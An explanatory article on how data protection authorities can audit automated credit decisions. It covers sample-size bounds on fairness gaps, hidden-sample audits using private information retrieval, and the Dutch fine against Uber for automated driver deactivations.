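Take 1,000 citizens and 1,000 recent immigrants, of whom the audited model approves 600 and 550, a gap of 5 points. A later model can widen the gap only by approving some of the 400 citizens it used to refuse or refusing some of the 550 immigrants it used to approve. That makes 950 people. If the authority has checked B decisions, the gap can still grow by at least

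(950 − B) / 1,000

If the authority checks 200 decisions, the gap could still increase by 75 points. A later model could agree with the audit in all 200 cases and have a gap of 80 points. To rule out any increase, the authority would have to check the decisions for all 950 people.

This figure even assumes that the authority chose the best possible 200 people, as if it had known everyone's decision in advance. Such a sample would give a distorted picture of the current gap. If the authority instead takes 100 people from each group and wants to estimate the gap to within 2 points, the possible increase is at least 84 points, because measuring the current gap accurately leaves fewer cases for guarding against a later increase.

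A real lender could not easily use a model that flexible. When Verma and colleagues tried this with ordinary statistical models and neural networks on three data sets, including German credit data, the gap grew by less than the theory allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it. The formula Ana's lender uses has three weights, so a few well-chosen scores determine every other answer, and the bound is far too pessimistic.

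The authority can also check the lender again later. It could use a dated commitment to the audited model to verify that the lender still uses that model, and regular samples of real decisions to see whether the gap has changed.

### Why clever queries may not help

An evaluator can learn about many other applicants from each answer Ana's lender gives. If the lender approves someone who earns 4,000 euros a month, it will approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns 5,000. The evaluator can use such patterns to decide what to ask next.

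If a model is sufficiently flexible, an evaluator cannot infer its decision about one applicant from its decision about another. In 2024, Augustin Godinot and other researchers proved that for such models, no strategy for choosing queries does better than picking cases at random if the company may change the model as long as it keeps the answers it has already given. Verma and colleagues build on that result.

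This doesn't contradict the finding by Hartmann and colleagues that choosing queries based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed. The models they tested behaved fairly regularly, and nobody was changing them in response to the audit. Verma and colleagues also found that choosing cases close to the boundary between approval and refusal left less room for later changes to the model than choosing at random, even with neural networks. Their networks were evidently less flexible than the theorem assumes. An authority can therefore use carefully chosen queries to investigate a model, but if it distrusts the company, it shouldn't assume that they guarantee more than random ones would.

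### What the authority already knows

An authority can also compare the company's answers with those it would expect from a competent lender. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study how much protection this gives in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. Their auditor checks whether the approval gap in a set of answers is acceptable and whether the answers are plausible.

Suppose the authority has records of 1,000 borrowers and knows who repaid. It expects a competent model to be wrong about no more than 200 of them. The lender's actual model is wrong about 180 and has too large a gap. If the authority receives answers that show no gap but are wrong about 230 borrowers, it has reason to think that they don't come from a model anyone would use to lend money. Answers that show no gap and are wrong about 195 borrowers would pass both tests.

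The comparison is useless if the company knows what the authority will compare its answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the company can then always find answers that pass both tests, provided any exist. The authority therefore can't rely on a public data set or on records it obtained from the company, because the company knows what is in both.

With private records, the chance of detecting false answers rises with the number of recorded outcomes that would have to be different for the groups to come out equal. If the groups' outcomes are already nearly equal, answers that show no gap look plausible and the test catches almost nothing. If the authority tolerates less disagreement with the records, it catches more false answers but also puts more honest lenders under suspicion.

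The theory rules out that second risk by assuming that an honest company's answers always look plausible. In practice, an honest lender's answers may look implausible because its model is bad. They may also look much like altered answers if the lender accepted more defaults in order to approve both groups at the same rate. The authority also needs suitable records, and records of past loans cover only people whom some lender approved.

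### Audits that hide the sample

Godinot and colleagues proposed another safeguard in August 2026, which keeps the company from knowing which of its answers count. It has three steps:

1. The authority and the company agree on a long list of test cases.
2. The company records its model's answer to every case, and sends the authority a code that fixes those answers without revealing them.
3. The authority picks a random sample and retrieves only the answers to those cases, without the company learning which they are.

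The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking something up in a database without showing its owner what. Suppose the list has four cases and the authority wants the third answer:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's answer (1 = approve) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Authority's selection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The two multiplied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

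The bottom row adds up to 1, which is the third answer. The authority encrypts its selection before sending it, using a type of encryption that allows sums on encrypted numbers. The company multiplies and adds without being able to read the selection or the total, which only the authority can decrypt.

The company then has to consider the whole list, because any case on it might be in the sample. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers would have to be false for a company with too large a gap to be confident of passing:

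(gap − limit + √[2 × ln(4/δ) / n]) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the sample, N is its size on the whole list, and δ is the company's accepted risk of failing. The square root accounts for random variation in the sample.

Suppose the list contains 100,000 cases and the sample 10,000, both split equally between men and women. The gap between the two groups is 6 points, and the limit is 5. In an ordinary audit of 10,000 cases, 50 false answers (0.5%) would be enough to pass. With a hidden sample and a 5% risk of failing, the formula gives about 2,600 false answers among the 100,000 (2.6%). The chance that 20 check cases expose a false answer therefore rises from 9.5% to about 41%.

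That overstates the protection somewhat. The formula gives a sufficient number of false answers, with a generous allowance for chance. A standard approximation puts the number nearer 1,300, which lowers the chance of detection to about 23%. The advantage also depends on the company wanting to be nearly certain of passing. If it accepts even odds, the proportion of false answers need not be higher than in an ordinary audit, and the check cases are no more likely to expose a false answer.

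Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to credit card default, COMPAS and hate speech data. Hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance stayed very low even with 50 check cases. An authority that wants to protect small minorities should therefore make sure the list contains many cases from those groups.

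Retrieving answers this way is fast and uses little data. With a database large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. At that rate, retrieving 10,000 answers would take 11 seconds and 80 megabytes, not counting the preparation. The company has to run its model on many more cases than in an ordinary audit, but it doesn't have to change the model or produce a proof about it, as it would with zero-knowledge methods. The company also reveals no more answers than before, so it should find it harder to object on grounds of secrecy.

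### The Uber fine

In the largest recent European case about automated decisions, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros on 17 August 2026 for the way it had blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority found that this broke the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

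The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

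According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, the new fine was based on the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The two authorities cooperated on checks and on analysing the evidence they obtained, but neither CNIL's account nor the Board's summary lists it.

Uber's outputs alone could not have proved whether a person reviewed its decisions. Suppose records show that the company blocked every driver whose average rating fell below some threshold. Software may have done this alone, or an employee may have looked at each case and agreed. To tell the difference, an authority needs activity logs, written procedures or testimony from the people who were supposed to do the reviewing, but not the weights of the model that detected fraud. This supports giving authorities more access to the organisation's records rather than to the model's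 inner workings.

The parties still disagree on this point. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling's Reuters report based on the decision, describes some of the behaviour that Uber's systems treated as suspicious, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Records of outcomes can be used to check that figure, but not to determine whether anyone reviewed those cases.

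Outputs are more useful to an authority once a company can show that a person was involved. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), draft guidance from the Dutch authority requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when they should. If reviewers confirmed every recommendation in a random sample of 1,000 records, the authority can be 95% confident that they overrule fewer than 0.3% of recommendations. The reviewers may approve whatever they see, or the recommendations may have been good. The authority could test which is true by giving the reviewers some cases with obvious mistakes.

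The fine comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The appeal may overturn it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge. Courts have supported closer scrutiny in some smaller cases. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

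Drivers whom Uber blocked in 2018 waited eight years for this decision. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. If the decision stands, the drivers will be in a better position than most claimants, because an authority with powers they lacked has already established how Uber made its decisions.

### What a supervisor should ask for

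An authority that receives a complaint about Ana's lender can match its requests to what it wants to find out:

| Question | What inputs and outputs can do | What else the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender refuse someone its published rule accepts? | One verified case settles it | Nothing |
| How large was last year's approval gap? | A random sample of real decisions gives an estimate | Assurance that the records are complete |
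| Would Ana have got the loan with another year at her address? | One chosen query settles it | Assurance that the same model answers |
| Did the lender apply one rule to everybody? | A mismatch disproves it, but matching cases don't prove it | The program, and evidence of which version ran |
| Did a person review the refusals? | They show how often reviewers departed from the score | Logs, procedures and interviews |
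| Why does the formula count years at an address? | They can't answer this | Minutes, repayment records and the alternatives the lender tested |

For the second and third questions, the authority should prefer evidence that the lender didn't prepare for the audit, such as refusal letters or applications submitted under a cover identity. If it has to rely on answers the lender supplies, it should include check cases and treat a result near the limit as inconclusive.

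The AI Act's requirement that authorities examine source code only as a last resort makes some sense for a large model, whose code and weights few authorities could interpret. It makes much less sense for a one-line rule like the one Ana's lender uses, which takes less time to read than a test takes to design. A data protection authority can ask the lender for the rule.
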